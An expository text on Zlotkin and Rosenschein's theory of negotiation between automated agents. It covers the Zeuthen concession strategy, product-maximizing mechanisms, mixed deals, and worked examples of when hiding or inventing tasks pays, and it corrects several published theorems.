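Under the Zeuthen strategy, both agents concede when their risks are equal, even if one concession would be enough. Zlotkin and Rosenschein noticed this problem in 1989 and gave an example in which two postmen each have one letter to deliver to the same address. The negotiation set contains two pure deals: agent 1 takes both letters, or agent 2 does. If the round trip is 2 units long, the agent who stays behind saves 2 units and the other saves nothing.

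Each agent begins by proposing that the other go. Both risks are 1, so in the second round each agent offers to go itself, and a coin toss decides between them. Each can expect to save 1 unit. But if agent 2 knows that agent 1 uses the Zeuthen strategy, it can repeat its first offer. Agent 1 then concedes and takes both letters, and agent 2 saves 2 units for certain. The strategy is therefore not in equilibrium.

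The problem arises when two deals with different utilities tie for the highest product, as with (4, 2) and (2, 4). Once each agent has offered the deal that it prefers, they face this game, in which the first number in each cell is agent 1's expected utility:

| | Agent 2 concedes | Agent 2 stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 concedes** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Agent 1 stands firm** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

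This is the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm if the other will give way, but both lose badly if neither gives way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proposed that the agents randomise at this point, with probabilities that make each indifferent between conceding and standing firm. They called the result the *extended Zeuthen strategy* and stated that it is in equilibrium.

In this game, each agent would have to stand firm with probability 1/3. An agent that stands firm then expects 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, and one that concedes expects 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2, which is also 8/3. The general formula in the 1989 paper is misprinted for one of the agents and would give it a probability of −1/3 here, but the formula for the expected utilities is correct. The paper also calls this the game's only equilibrium, but there are two others, each with one agent standing firm and the other conceding. These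 waste nothing, but a standard that recommends the same strategy to every agent cannot specify which one should concede.

When the agents randomise, both stand firm with probability 1/9 and lose the whole gain, so each expects 8/3 instead of the 3 it would get from a coin toss. The loss is much larger in the example of the single address. An agent that concedes there gets nothing if the other stands firm, so conceding is never better than standing firm and is sometimes worse. The equilibrium probability of conceding is therefore zero. Both agents stand firm and walk to the same address, so under the extended strategy they gain nothing from negotiating.

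In the 1996 paper on task oriented domains, Zlotkin and Rosenschein write that the monotonic concession protocol has, for every type of deal, an equilibrium strategy that leads to the highest product of utilities. They cite the 1989 paper for the strategies. The extended strategy does not guarantee this result for pure deals that tie, because it sometimes leads to conflict.

Mixed deals avoid the difficulty. The 1989 paper states that the ordinary Zeuthen strategy is in equilibrium when agents can offer lotteries, and the same example suggests why. Suppose that (4, 2) and (2, 4) come from the same division of tasks with the roles exchanged. A fair lottery over the roles is then worth (3, 3), and the agents can offer it. From the opening offers of (4, 2) and (2, 4), both agents concede to (3, 3). If agent 2 instead repeats its opening offer while agent 1 offers (3, 3), they have not yet agreed.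 Agent 1's risk is now 1/3 and agent 2's is 1/4, so agent 2 gains nothing by waiting, because it must concede in the next round or face conflict.

### Going straight to the answer

If both agents know each other's tasks and can work out where the concessions will lead, they have little reason to make them one by one. In the 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin described a *one-step protocol*, in which the agents calculate the agreement point and go straight to it. They said that strategy hardly matters as long as both sides have complete information.

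The agents may propose different deals, so the protocol needs a rule for choosing between them. One option is to have each agent submit one deal from the negotiation set, choose the deal with the higher product of the two agents' utilities, and toss a coin if the products are equal. Each agent's best strategy is then to submit its favorite among the deals with the highest product. If the other agent does this, a deal with a lower product will lose.

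This solves the problem of the last step for pure deals. When the choice is between (4, 2) and (2, 4), each agent submits its favourite and the coin toss gives each an expected utility of 3. Neither can do better by holding out, because there is no later round in which the other could give way. The protocol is also simple, as the designers wanted, because it needs only one message from each agent, although the agents may still need a lot of computation to find the best deal.

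### Product maximizing mechanisms

Having two protocols with the same result, Zlotkin and Rosenschein stopped distinguishing between them. They defined a class of *product maximizing mechanisms* and proved their later theorems for the whole class. A mechanism belongs to it if it meets three requirements:

- The protocol gives every agent the same role.
- The recommended strategy is in Nash equilibrium with itself.
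- Two agents that use the strategy agree on a deal with the highest product of utilities.

The definition does not guarantee that such a deal exists or that any particular protocol belongs to the class. Because efficiency and stability are part of the definition, a designer who wants them must first prove that the proposed rules belong to the class. The one-step protocol with the tie-breaking rule above belongs to it whenever a best deal exists and the agents know each other's tasks. The later theorems therefore do not depend on the faulty treatment of ties in the concession protocol.

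Zlotkin and Rosenschein's two long papers of 1996 contain two different rules for deals that tie. In the main text of both, the agents choose the tied deal with the highest sum of utilities, and choose at random only if the sums are equal too. The formal definition in the task oriented paper doesn't mention sums and gives every tied deal an equal chance. If (2, 3) and (1, 6) tie with a product of 6, the agents always choose (1, 6) under the first rule, but only half the time under the second.

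The first rule conflicts with Nash's fourth condition, because the sum depends on the units. If agent 1's utilities were ten times as large, the deals would be worth (20, 3) and (10, 6). Their products would still tie, but the first deal would now have the larger sum, instead of the second. Zlotkin and Rosenschein can use the rule only because they assume designers can convert utilities into common units, which may be what they mean by calling their version of the condition more restrictive.

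The formal definition is safer in one respect, since it restricts the choice to the negotiation set. Two negative utilities have a positive product, so maximizing the product does not by itself guarantee individual rationality, although the main text says it does. Suppose one postman has a letter for an address 10 units east of the post office, and the other has one for an address 10 units west. Under the 1996 definition, the postmen can make a pure deal in which both of them visit both addresses. Each would walk 40 units instead of 20, for a utility of −20, and the product would be 400. The agents must discard such deals before they compare products.

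### Why lotteries divide the gain equally

In subadditive task oriented domains, mixed deals make most of these complications disappear. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that any product maximizing mechanism over mixed deals then gives both agents the same utility. The total they have to share is

G = c(T₁) + c(T₂) − c(T₁ ∪ T₂)

which is the cost of working separately minus the cost of having one agent do everything.

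The first step is to show that every mixed deal in the negotiation set has this total. Suppose a deal divides the tasks into D₁ and D₂. Whatever the odds of the lottery, one agent does D₁ and the other does D₂, so their expected costs add up to c(D₁) + c(D₂). This sum cannot be less than c(T₁ ∪ T₂), because costs are subadditive. It cannot be more either, because then the deal would not be Pareto optimal, by the earlier pooling argument. The expected costs therefore add up to exactly c(T₁ ∪ T₂), and the utilities add up to G.

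Now let agent 1's utility be u, so that agent 2's is G − u. The product of the two is

u(G − u) = G²/4 − (u − G/2)²

The squared term is never negative, so the product is highest when it is zero, which means that u = G/2.

It remains to check that some deal achieves this division. An all-or-nothing deal does, if agent 1 performs all the tasks with probability

p = [c(T₁ ∪ T₂) + c(T₁) − c(T₂)] / 2c(T₁ ∪ T₂)

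Adding tasks never lowers the cost, so neither c(T₁) nor c(T₂) can exceed c(T₁ ∪ T₂), and p lies between 0 and 1. Zlotkin and Rosenschein omit this step from their proof of the theorem, though the same probability appears in the next theorem's proof.

For the postmen on the ring road, p is (7 + 6 − 4)/14, which is the 9/14 given earlier. This lottery divides the savings equally, but it doesn't divide the work equally or make each agent's savings proportional to its stand-alone cost. Agent 1 saves a quarter of its stand-alone cost and agent 2 saves three eighths.

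Every deal in the negotiation set has the same sum of utilities, so the two tie-breaking rules lead to the same utilities here, and maximizing the product doesn't reduce the agents' total utility. Several mixed deals may tie, because different divisions of the tasks can have the same total cost, but they all give each agent G/2.

The theorem requires subadditivity, which the delivery domain lacks. With one warehouse on each side of the distribution point, the formula gives G = 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The agents have no reason to share this loss equally, and each makes its own delivery.

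Other theories of fair bargaining lead to the same division. The egalitarian solution gives both agents equal gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain. Zhang, in *Axiomatic Characterization of Task Oriented Negotiation*, found that both coincide with Nash's solution in every task oriented domain once the agents can draw lots over possible agreements. In a subadditive domain, this is because either agent could gain at most G, by leaving the other with no gain, so equal gains are also equal fractions of the maximum. The designers at the standards meeting therefore don't have to choose among these three ideas of fairness. Zhang also used the shared axioms to construct an approximate solution for agents that cannot draw lots.

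### Holding the loser to the deal

The division is equal only before the draw. Whoever loses the lottery on the ring road has to walk 7 units. The loser would prefer to break the agreement and deliver only its own letters, which would take agent 1 6 units and agent 2 4 units.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein would normally want perfect equilibrium, which rules out such temptations, but they accept Nash equilibrium because they can add a penalty to the rules. On the ring road, any penalty worth more than 3 units of walking would keep both postmen to the deal.

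Without the penalty, a company could program its agent to accept the lottery, stay at home if it wins and deliver only its own letters if it loses. Such an agent would do better on average than one that honours the deal, so honouring it would not even be a Nash equilibrium. Zlotkin and Rosenschein say that agents must carry out the result of a coin toss even when doing so is no longer rational. They left the design of self-enforcing agreements to future work.

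## When does it pay to lie about one's tasks?

The mechanisms described so far work only if each agent knows the other's tasks. For agents that lack this knowledge, Zlotkin and Rosenschein in 1989 added a round before the first offer, called the "-1 phase". Both agents announce their tasks simultaneously and then negotiate as if the announcements were true. The map and the lengths of the roads are common knowledge, so an agent can lie only about its tasks. Without such a round, an agent can achieve the same effect as lying by bargaining as though its tasks were different.

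### Three kinds of lie

An agent can *hide* a task, as when a postman leaves a letter out of his announcement and delivers it privately. It can also invent a task, which is a *phantom* if the agent could not produce it on demand and a *decoy* if it could. If a postman invents a letter, it is a decoy if he can write one when his colleague asks for it. How easily an agent can produce an invented task depends on the domain.

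The difference affects whether the other agent can discover the lie. In the 1989 paper, an agent can verify that its own letters reached their addresses, but not what happened to anyone else's. A phantom letter is therefore safe as long as the liar is supposed to deliver it. If the deal gives it to the other agent, that agent will ask for the letter and discover the lie. Hidden letters and decoys are never discovered this way.

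Zlotkin and Rosenschein combined the three lies with three kinds of deal and the three cost classes (modular, concave and subadditive). Their table of 1996 has 27 entries:

| Cost class | Deals allowed | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | lying may pay | lying may pay | lying may pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | truth* | truth if punished | lying may pay |
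| Subadditive | Mixed | lying may pay | truth if punished | lying may pay |
| Concave | Pure | lying may pay | lying may pay | lying may pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | truth* | truth | truth |
| Concave | Mixed | lying may pay | truth | truth |
| Modular | Pure | lying may pay | truth | truth |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | truth* | truth | truth |
| Modular | Mixed | lying may pay | truth | truth |

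"Truth" means that the lie never benefits an agent in any encounter in the class, provided the other agent is honest and the mechanism is product maximizing. "Lying may pay" means that the lie benefits an agent in at least one encounter. "Truth if punished" means that the lie could benefit an agent, but the other agent always has some chance of discovering it, so a large enough penalty deters it.

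Zlotkin and Rosenschein fill all 27 entries of the table with four theorems and four examples, because many results carry over from one entry to another. A guarantee that lying doesn't pay in subadditive domains also covers concave and modular domains, which are special cases. A profitable lie in a modular domain is also a profitable lie in the two broader classes. Similar links hold among the kinds of deal and among the kinds of lie.

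The three entries marked with an asterisk are wrong. Hiding a task can benefit an agent with all-or-nothing deals even in a modular domain, as an example below shows.

### Lies that exploit indivisible tasks

Suppose two postmen each have a letter for a near address, 1 unit from the post office, and another for a far address, 2 units away along a different road. Each would walk 6 units alone. With pure deals, the best they can do is send one to each address. The one who goes to the near address walks 2 units and saves 4, while the other walks 4 and saves 2. A coin toss decides who goes where, so each expects to save 3.

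Agent 1 now invents a letter for a third address, 3 units beyond the near one on the same road. A round trip there is 8 units, more than agent 2 would walk alone, so agent 2 will refuse to go. Agent 1 must therefore "deliver" the phantom letter, and since it will supposedly pass the near address anyway, it also takes both letters for that address. Agent 2 goes to the far address. Agent 1 actually turns back at the near address after 1 unit. It saves 4 units for certain, and agent 2 cannot find out.

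Agent 1 could do just as well by hiding its letter for the near address. It would then appear to need only 4 units of walking, all to reach the far address. The deal with the highest product sends agent 2 to the far address and agent 1 to the near one, where agent 1 claims to have no letter. Each agent appears to save 2 units, but agent 1 really saves 4.

The phantom task helps the liar because the near address lies on the way to the invented one. In a modular domain every task has a fixed cost, so no task is on the way to another, and inventing tasks doesn't help even with pure deals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's proof of this relies on the false claim that both agents always expect the same utility. For a counterexample, suppose that on a star-shaped map agent 1 has letters for two addresses that cost 1 and 3 units to visit, and agent 2 has a letter only for the second. The deal with the highest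 product of utilities sends agent 1 to the second address and agent 2 to the first, which saves agent 1 one unit and agent 2 two.

The theorem is still true. Every efficient pure deal in a modular domain has the same total utility, so the mechanism chooses the one that divides it most evenly. If the liar keeps an invented task, it adds equally to the liar's baseline and apparent cost, so it does not affect the choice between deals. If the other agent takes the task, the liar appears to have saved the cost of doing it. The mechanism counts this imaginary saving as part of the liar's share and gives the liar less real help.

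### Inventing tasks when a lottery decides

These lies exploit the gaps between one division of tasks and the next, and lotteries remove those gaps. With an all-or-nothing deal, the phantom letter above makes it appear that agent 1 would walk 12 units on its own instead of 6. The agents then agree that agent 1 will do everything with probability 3/4. If chosen, it will skip the phantom letter and walk 6 units, so it expects to walk 4.5. Because the lie has made it responsible for more of the work, it saves only 1.5 units, half of what it would have saved by being honest.

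In concave domains, an agent never benefits from inventing tasks. Let s₁ and s₂ be the agents' true stand-alone costs and J the cost of having one agent do everything, so that the gain from cooperation is s₁ + s₂ − J. If agent 1 invents some tasks, they raise its own declared cost at least as much as the declared joint cost, because adding tasks to a list never raises its cost by more than adding them to a shorter list within it. The declared gain is therefore at least as large as the real one. Agent 2 receives half of the declared gain, and it keeps that full amount because its own tasks are genuine. But the agents must still complete all the genuine tasks between them, which costs at least J, so their real utilities cannot add up to more than the real gain. Agent 1 is left with at most half of the real gain, which it would have received by telling the truth. The argument holds for every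 mixed deal and for both phantom and decoy tasks, and it doesn't rely on a penalty for lying.

Without concavity, an invented task can add a great deal to the joint round even when it adds nothing to one agent's own round. On the ring road with a shortcut, the postmen's stand-alone costs are 6 and 4, the joint cost is 7, and honest agents save 1.5 units each. If agent 1 also claims to have a letter for h, the place on the shortcut, its stand-alone cost stays at 6 but the joint cost appears to be 9. The declared saving falls from 3 units to 1, and the agents agree on a lottery that appears to save each of them 0.5.

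The lottery makes agent 1 responsible for the whole round with probability 11/18, down from 9/14. If agent 1 is chosen, it skips h and walks only 7 units. Its expected walk is 7 × 11/18, or about 4.28 units, so it saves about 1.72. Agent 2 saves only 0.5, because with probability 7/18 it walks the full 9 units, including a detour to deliver a letter that agent 1 made up. The two savings add up to 2.22 instead of 3, and the difference is the expected length of that detour.

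If agent 1 couldn't produce the letter, the lie would be a phantom, and agent 2 would discover it with probability 7/18. The lie gains agent 1 about 0.22 units on average, so a penalty equal to 4/7 of a unit of walking would be enough to cancel the benefit. Other encounters may need larger penalties, since the gain may be greater or discovery less likely. The 1989 paper made the penalty infinite, so it didn't need this calculation. No penalty works against decoys, because agent 2 never finds out that the letter was fake.

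### A decoy that needs no spying

In the ring road example, agent 1 appears to need a detailed picture of agent 2's round to choose a decoy that makes the joint trip so much longer. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that it needs to know only that its own tasks are the costlier ones. The reason is visible in the probability that agent 1 has to do everything:

p = 1/2 + (s₁ − s₂) / 2J

If s₁ is larger than s₂, agent 1's probability p of doing the work is more than one half, but a larger J brings p closer to one half. Agent 1 can therefore announce decoys on its own route, which add nothing to s₁. They cannot make the joint trip shorter, so p either falls or stays the same. Agent 1 will not carry out the decoys if it is chosen, so its real cost in that case is still the original J, and the lie may help it but cannot hurt it.

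This seems to me more serious for the designers than a lie that requires full information, because a postman with an unusually long round can often guess that his colleague has less to do.

The lie has no effect in a concave domain, where a task that adds nothing to agent 1's own trip also adds nothing to the joint trip. It hurts agent 1 if its tasks actually take less work than the other agent's, contrary to what it believed, because a larger J then raises its chance of doing the work.

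### Hiding tasks when a lottery decides

Lotteries also make hiding less attractive. In an example from the 1989 paper, eight places lie 1 unit apart on a ring, with the post office at a. Agent 1 has letters for b and f, and agent 2 has one for e. Each would walk 8 units alone, and one agent can deliver everything in the same 8 units, so honest agents toss a coin and expect to save 4 each. With pure deals, agent 1 can hide its letter for b and appear to need only 6 units. It will then refuse to walk 8, so agent 2 has to deliver to e and f while agent 1 walks to b and back, which takes 2 units and saves 6. With an all-or-nothing deal, the same lie leaves agent 1 with a 3/8 chance of walking the whole ring and a 5/8 chance of walking only to b and back. It expects to walk 4.25 units and save 3.75, less than the 4 it would expect to save by being honest.

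Zlotkin and Rosenschein made two claims about all-or-nothing deals that are false as stated, although part of the first can be saved. The first is that hiding tasks never pays in any subadditive domain. The second, which they had already announced in the abstract of their 1993 paper, is that no lie or combination of lies pays in concave domains.

Suppose that agent 1 hides tasks that would cost h on their own. Its declared stand-alone cost is now s₁′ and the declared joint cost is J′, so it has to do everything with probability

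q = 1/2 + (s₁′ − s₂) / 2J′

With probability q, agent 1 is chosen and its cost is J, which covers the hidden tasks too. Otherwise it does only the hidden tasks, at cost h. Its expected cost is therefore h + q(J − h).

Assume that the list agent 1 declares costs no more than agent 2's, so that s₁′ ≤ s₂. Because of subadditivity, J − h is at most J′, and it follows that

q(J − h) ≥ (J − h)/2 − (s₂ − s₁′)/2

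Adding h to both sides shows that agent 1's expected cost is at least (J + h + s₁′ − s₂)/2. Subadditivity also means that h + s₁′ is at least s₁, so agent 1's expected cost is at least (J + s₁ − s₂)/2, the expected cost of an honest agent. Under this assumption, agent 1 cannot lower its expected cost by hiding tasks.

Agent 1 can benefit from hiding letters if its declared list still costs more to deliver than agent 2's. Take a star-shaped map with five addresses, each 1 unit from the post office. Agent 1 has letters for all five and agent 2 has letters for two of them, so delivering alone would cost them 10 and 4 units, and one agent delivering everything would cost 10. If both are honest, agent 1 delivers everything with probability 0.8, and each agent saves 2 units on average.

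Now agent 1 hides one of the letters whose address is also on agent 2's list. Agent 1's declared cost falls to 8, but the joint cost is still 10 because agent 2 has declared the same address. The probability that agent 1 makes all the deliveries drops to 0.7. If it is chosen, it passes the address on its route and delivers the hidden letter without walking farther. If not, it makes a special trip of 2 units. Its expected walk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 units, so it saves 2.4 instead of 2, while agent 2's saving falls from 2 to 1.

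This domain is modular, so the example refutes all three marked entries in the table. It also refutes the theorem in the 1989 paper that no safe lie pays if the agents always agree on the all-or-nothing deal. *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, by Yagodnick and Rosenschein, reprints the table and extends the claim about hiding to any number of agents. The extended claim also fails, because it includes the two-agent case.

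The published proofs contain different errors. The proof for subadditive domains takes a quantity multiplied by s₂ − s₁ and replaces it with a smaller one, which is valid only if agent 1's true tasks cost no more than agent 2's. The proof for concave domains shows that hiding tasks lowers agent 1's *apparent* utility, but treats this as the real utility. In the example, hiding lowers the apparent utility from 2 to 1 but raises the real utility to 2.4.

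In modular domains, the effect of hiding one task has an exact formula. If the task is not on agent 2's list, hiding it changes nothing. If it is on both lists, agent 1's utility changes by

h(s₁ − h − s₂) / 2J

which is 2 × 4 / 20 = 0.4 in the example. An agent whose round will still look longer than its colleague's after it hides a letter can therefore hide it without risk, even if it doesn't know which addresses they share. The sender of many faxes can do the same, since the fax domain is modular.

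### Hiding a letter in a mixed deal

In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured that their theorem about safe lies would hold for all mixed deals. By 1996 they had found a counterexample, again on a star with every address 1 unit from the center. Agent 1 has letters for a, c, d, e and f, and agent 2 has letters for a, b, c, d and e. Each would walk 10 units alone, and one postman could visit all six addresses in 12, so honest agents save 4 units each.

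Agent 1 hides its letter for a. The agents may then agree on a lottery in which one agent makes a short round to a and f and the other makes a long round to the remaining four addresses. Agent 1 gets the short round with probability 3/4. That round includes a, so agent 1 can deliver the hidden letter on the way and walk only 4 units. If it gets the long round, it walks 8 units and then 2 more to deliver the hidden letter. Its expected walk is 5.5 units, and it saves 4.5.

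The all-or-nothing deal has the same apparent utilities but would give agent 1 a real saving of only 3 5/6. Zlotkin and Rosenschein average the two deals to get 4 1/6, which is still more than 4. But 22 divisions of the six addresses tie for the highest product, and most are bad for the liar. If the mechanism gives every tied deal an equal chance, as their formal definition requires, the six addresses are interchangeable and agent 1's part includes address a with probability 5/12. Its average saving is then 3 5/6, so agent 1 does not gain by lying.

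The table's entry is still correct, because lying also helps with mixed deals in the five-address example above. Averaged over all the tied deals, the liar saves 2.4 units instead of 2.

The ring road decoy has a similar weakness when the agents can choose any mixed deal. One postman could walk the ring while the other goes only to h, for the same total of 9 units. Agent 1 would save only 1.1 units under that deal, and choosing between the two deals with equal probability would make the lie unprofitable. Lengthening the road from a to h to 1.5 units removes the tie, because h is then closer to d than to the post office. The decoy then raises agent 1's saving from 1.75 units to about 2.03, so this entry is also correct.

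### What honesty depends on

Each "truth" entry in the table assumes that the other agent is honest, because incentive compatibility here requires only that honesty be a Nash equilibrium. The 1989 test is demanding in that the potential liar knows the other agent's tasks and knows that the other agent will declare them truthfully. Even so, honesty can pass the test without being a dominant strategy, whereas it is dominant in the second-price telephone auction.

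The star with five addresses shows the difference. Suppose that both agents have letters for all five and use all-or-nothing deals. If both are honest, each saves 5 units, and neither can do better by hiding letters, inventing them or doing both. If agent 2 instead hides three of its letters and declares only two, agent 1 faces the same declaration and has the same costs as in the earlier example. It saves 2 units by telling the truth and 2.4 by hiding its own letter for one of the two addresses that agent 2 declared. A company therefore has no reason to program a dishonest agent for this encounter if it expects its rivals to follow the standard, but it may have a good one if it expects them to cheat.

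Agents in a task oriented domain can lie only about their lists of tasks. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) also found that an agent in a world of blocks can profit by lying about the final arrangement of blocks it wants.

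## When is a meeting between agents cooperative, a compromise or a conflict?

In a state oriented domain, a second agent can make a goal easier, harder or impossible to achieve. If one agent wants a block in a certain place, for example, another may want the same block somewhere else or need it as the base of a stack. A postman, by contrast, can always deliver his own letters, whatever his colleague does. Zlotkin and Rosenschein worked out when two agents in a state oriented domain have a deal that both would accept. They then sorted encounters into four types, according to whether each agent is better or worse off because of the other's presence.

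### States, plans and side effects

A state oriented domain is a tuple (S, A, 𝒥, c). S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the list of agents. 𝒥 is the set of *joint plans*, each of which moves the world from one state to another and specifies what every agent does. One agent's part in a joint plan is its *role*. The function c gives the cost of each role, and a role in which the agent does nothing has zero cost.

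In an encounter, each agent's goal is a fixed set of acceptable final states, so an agent cannot have the goal of frustrating whatever goal its opponent has. But if it knows that the opponent's goal is G₂, its own goal can be the set of all states outside G₂.

In a joint plan, each agent commits only to its own role and does so for the sake of its own goal, so the agents need not share a purpose. If one agent dropped out, the other would continue only if that was still in its interest.

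The main difference from a task oriented domain is that actions have side effects. In a task oriented domain, a postman never delivers a colleague's letter by accident, because the colleague has to mention the letter and hand it over first. Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrate side effects with a husband and wife who share a car. On a weekday, each would ideally drive to work, but if one takes the car, the other cannot. He can drop her off and continue to his own workplace, but his trip is then longer than if he drove alone. At the weekend, he wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and she wants to drive to a baseball game. When she leaves, she clears the garage for him without the two of them having to arrange anything.

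Limited space can have the same effect as a shared car. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's domains, agents move containers between warehouses that can fill up, so one agent may unload a container into the last space that another agent needs.

Even if some state satisfies both agents' goals, they may have no way to reach it. Some goals, such as carrying a heavy table, need several agents acting at once. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the number of agents needed the goal's "parallelism factor", and set it to infinity if no number is enough.

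### The slotted blocks world

Most of their examples use a table with a limited set of numbered slots, in each of which blocks can be stacked to any height. An agent can hold only one block at a time. It can pick up the top block of a stack, and it can put the block it is holding in an empty slot or on top of a stack. Each operation costs 1.

Two agents can help each other here by holding blocks. Suppose a black block is on top of a white one, and an agent wants to reverse them without changing the slot. Working alone, it moves the black block to a second slot and the white one to a third, then returns the black block and puts the white one on top. It moves each block twice, which takes 8 operations. If two agents work together, each lifts one block. The agent with the black block puts it down first, and the other puts the white block on top. This takes 4 operations, 2 for each agent.

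The postmen could save work by having one of them do everything. With the stack of blocks, however, an all-or-nothing deal would lose the whole saving from working together, because one agent alone needs twice as many operations as a pair.

### When an acceptable deal exists

Several joint plans may satisfy both agents. For example, one plan may have roles that require 6 and 3 units of work, while another has two roles that require 5 each. The second plan divides the work more evenly, but the first takes less work in total. If the agents choose the first plan and toss a coin for the roles, each expects to do 4.5 units of work, which is better for both than the second plan.

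This kind of agreement is called a *mixed joint plan*, the counterpart of the mixed deal between postmen. The agents choose a joint plan that leads to a state that satisfies both their goals, then draw lots to decide who takes which of its two roles.

Let b₁ and b₂ be the agents' baselines for measuring utility. For the moment, these are their stand-alone costs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that the negotiation set contains at least one deal exactly when some joint plan reaches a state in both goals and also meets two conditions:

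- The *sum condition*: the two roles together cost no more than b₁ + b₂.
- The *min condition*: the cheaper role costs no more than the smaller baseline.

To see why, let r be the cost of the cheaper role and R the cost of the more expensive one, and number the agents so that b₁ ≤ b₂.

Suppose first that the agents have an acceptable deal. Whatever the odds of the lottery, the agents take one role each, so their expected costs add up to r + R. Neither agent's expected cost exceeds its baseline, so r + R cannot exceed b₁ + b₂. Agent 1 must take one of the two roles, so its expected cost is at least r, and r therefore cannot exceed b₁.

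Now suppose that a plan meets both conditions. If R is no more than b₂, the agents don't need a lottery, because agent 1 can take the cheaper role and agent 2 the more expensive one. If R is greater than b₂, neither agent would accept the expensive role for certain. Let agent 1 take it with probability

(b₁ − r) / (R − r)

and otherwise take the cheaper one. Agent 1 then expects to pay exactly b₁. Agent 2 expects to pay the remainder, r + R − b₁, which is no more than b₂ because of the sum condition.

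This deal is acceptable to both agents, but it must also be Pareto optimal to belong to the negotiation set. Among the plans that meet both conditions, choose one with the lowest total cost. If some other deal were better for one agent and no worse for the other, both would accept it, so its plan would meet the two conditions as well. Its total cost would also be lower, which is impossible because we chose the cheapest plan. (A cheapest plan always exists if costs are whole numbers, as they are with blocks.)

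The sum condition alone does not guarantee a deal that both agents will accept. Suppose the only plan that reaches both goals has two roles costing 4 each, and the baselines are 1 and 9. The roles cost 8 in total and the baselines add up to 10, so the agents appear to have 2 units to share. But agent 1's cost is 4 in either role, and a lottery between the roles cannot lower it, so agent 1 will refuse. Agent 2 would be willing to compensate agent 1, but has no money to offer and cannot take over any of agent 1's work. If the roles cost 1 and 7 instead, the total would be the same, but agent 1 could take the role that costs 1 and both agents would accept.

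### Two limits of the theorem

A mixed joint plan works only if it still reaches both goals after the agents swap roles. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that either agent can perform either role at the same cost, but the result may still depend on who performs which role. Swapping roles doesn't change the result with blocks, as long as the goals don't mention who moved them. But if the couple with the car swapped roles, the wife would drop her husband at her workplace and drive on to his.

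The theorem also covers only lotteries over the roles in a single plan. Suppose two agents can achieve both goals by working together, at a cost of 4 each, or one of them can do everything alone at a cost of 14. Agent 1's baseline is 3 and agent 2's is 10. Working together fails the min condition, and the one-agent plan fails the sum condition, so no mixed joint plan is acceptable. But they could toss a fair coin between working together and having agent 2 do everything. Agent 1's expected cost would then be 2 and agent 2's would be 9, so each would gain 1. Agents with an empty negotiation set may therefore still be able to benefit each other through another type of deal.

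### Three baselines for one encounter

The choice of baseline matters just as much. In one example, a table has three slots, with a white block in slot 1, a black block in slot 2, and two grey blocks stacked in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the white block in slot 2, on top of another block. Agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1, also on top of another block.

Either agent alone would need only 2 operations. Agent 1 would put the white block on the black one, and agent 2 would do the reverse. But each plan uses the other agent's block as a base, so they can't both succeed. Satisfying both agents requires using the grey blocks as the two bases and moving all four blocks.

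The joint plan with the fewest operations moves each block once and takes 8 operations. One agent picks up the white block and holds it. The other moves a grey block to slot 1, puts the black block on top of it, and moves the second grey block to slot 2. The first agent can then put down the white block. It has done 2 operations and the other agent 6. The agents can't divide the work more evenly without extra operations, because whichever agent lifts the first block has to hold it until its new base is in place.

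If the baseline is each agent's stand-alone cost, the agents have no acceptable deal, because these costs add up to 4 and the plan costs 8. Using this baseline here means assuming that an agent will refuse any extra work caused by the other's presence, even if refusing leaves it with nothing.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein show how unreasonable this can be with three agents that need a communication line that only two can use at once. Agents 1 and 3 each need it for 2 units of time, and agent 2 needs it for 3. Using the line has no cost, but each unit of waiting has a cost of 1. An agent alone in the world would never have to wait, so its cost would be 0. When all three share the line, at least one has to wait, and its utility under this baseline is negative. In one of the paper's schedules agent 3 waits for 2 units, and in another agent 2 does. Agents 2 and 3 could instead wait for 1 unit each,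 but then both would have negative utility. The agents would therefore fail to agree, and none of them would get to use the line.

The second baseline is the **worth** of a goal, the highest cost an agent would accept to have it achieved. The theorem and its proof stay the same, with worth in place of stand-alone cost. According to Zlotkin and Rosenschein's abstract, this makes agreement possible in "a wider class of joint-goal reachable situations", meaning encounters in which some joint plan can satisfy both agents.

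Suppose the plan's two roles cost 2 and 6, and agent 1 values its goal at 3 while agent 2 values its own at 6. The two worths add up to 9, which is 1 more than the plan's total cost, and the smaller worth covers the role that costs 2. A product-maximizing mechanism splits the remaining 1 unit of utility equally. It assigns agent 1 the role that costs 2 with probability 7/8 and the role that costs 6 with probability 1/8, so the expected costs are 2.5 for agent 1 and 5.5 for agent 2. Agent 2 does more of the work only because it reports a higher worth, so both agents have a reason to understate their worth.

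Measuring utility against worth instead of stand-alone cost also changes what zero utility means. An agent with zero utility is now only as well off as it would be if the blocks stayed where they were and it did no work, rather than as well off as it would be alone. An agent may therefore accept a deal even though it would do better alone.

But something must stop the agents from acting before they agree. With worth as the baseline, Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the starting state remains in place if the negotiation fails, yet each agent would gain more by moving first than from the deal. Agent 2 could immediately put the black block on the white one, achieving a goal worth 6 at a cost of 2. Its gain of 4 would be eight times what the deal gives it. Agent 1 would gain 1 by moving first, twice what it gets from the deal.

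**Tidiness.** An agent may have no upper limit on the cost it would accept, or its designer may have given it no way to calculate one. Such an agent still prefers deals with lower costs, but it has no worth from which to subtract those costs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose that such an agent should "clean up after himself". A *tidy* agent offers to do enough of the joint plan that the other agent is no worse off than it would be alone.

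In the encounter with the grey blocks, a tidy agent 1 would offer to take the role that requires 6 operations, leaving agent 2 with the 2 it would perform if it were alone. Agent 2 can make the same offer. If each agent's offer serves as its baseline, both baselines are 6, and the agents have a saving of 4 operations to share. They toss a fair coin for the roles, so each expects to perform 4 operations, 2 fewer than it offered.

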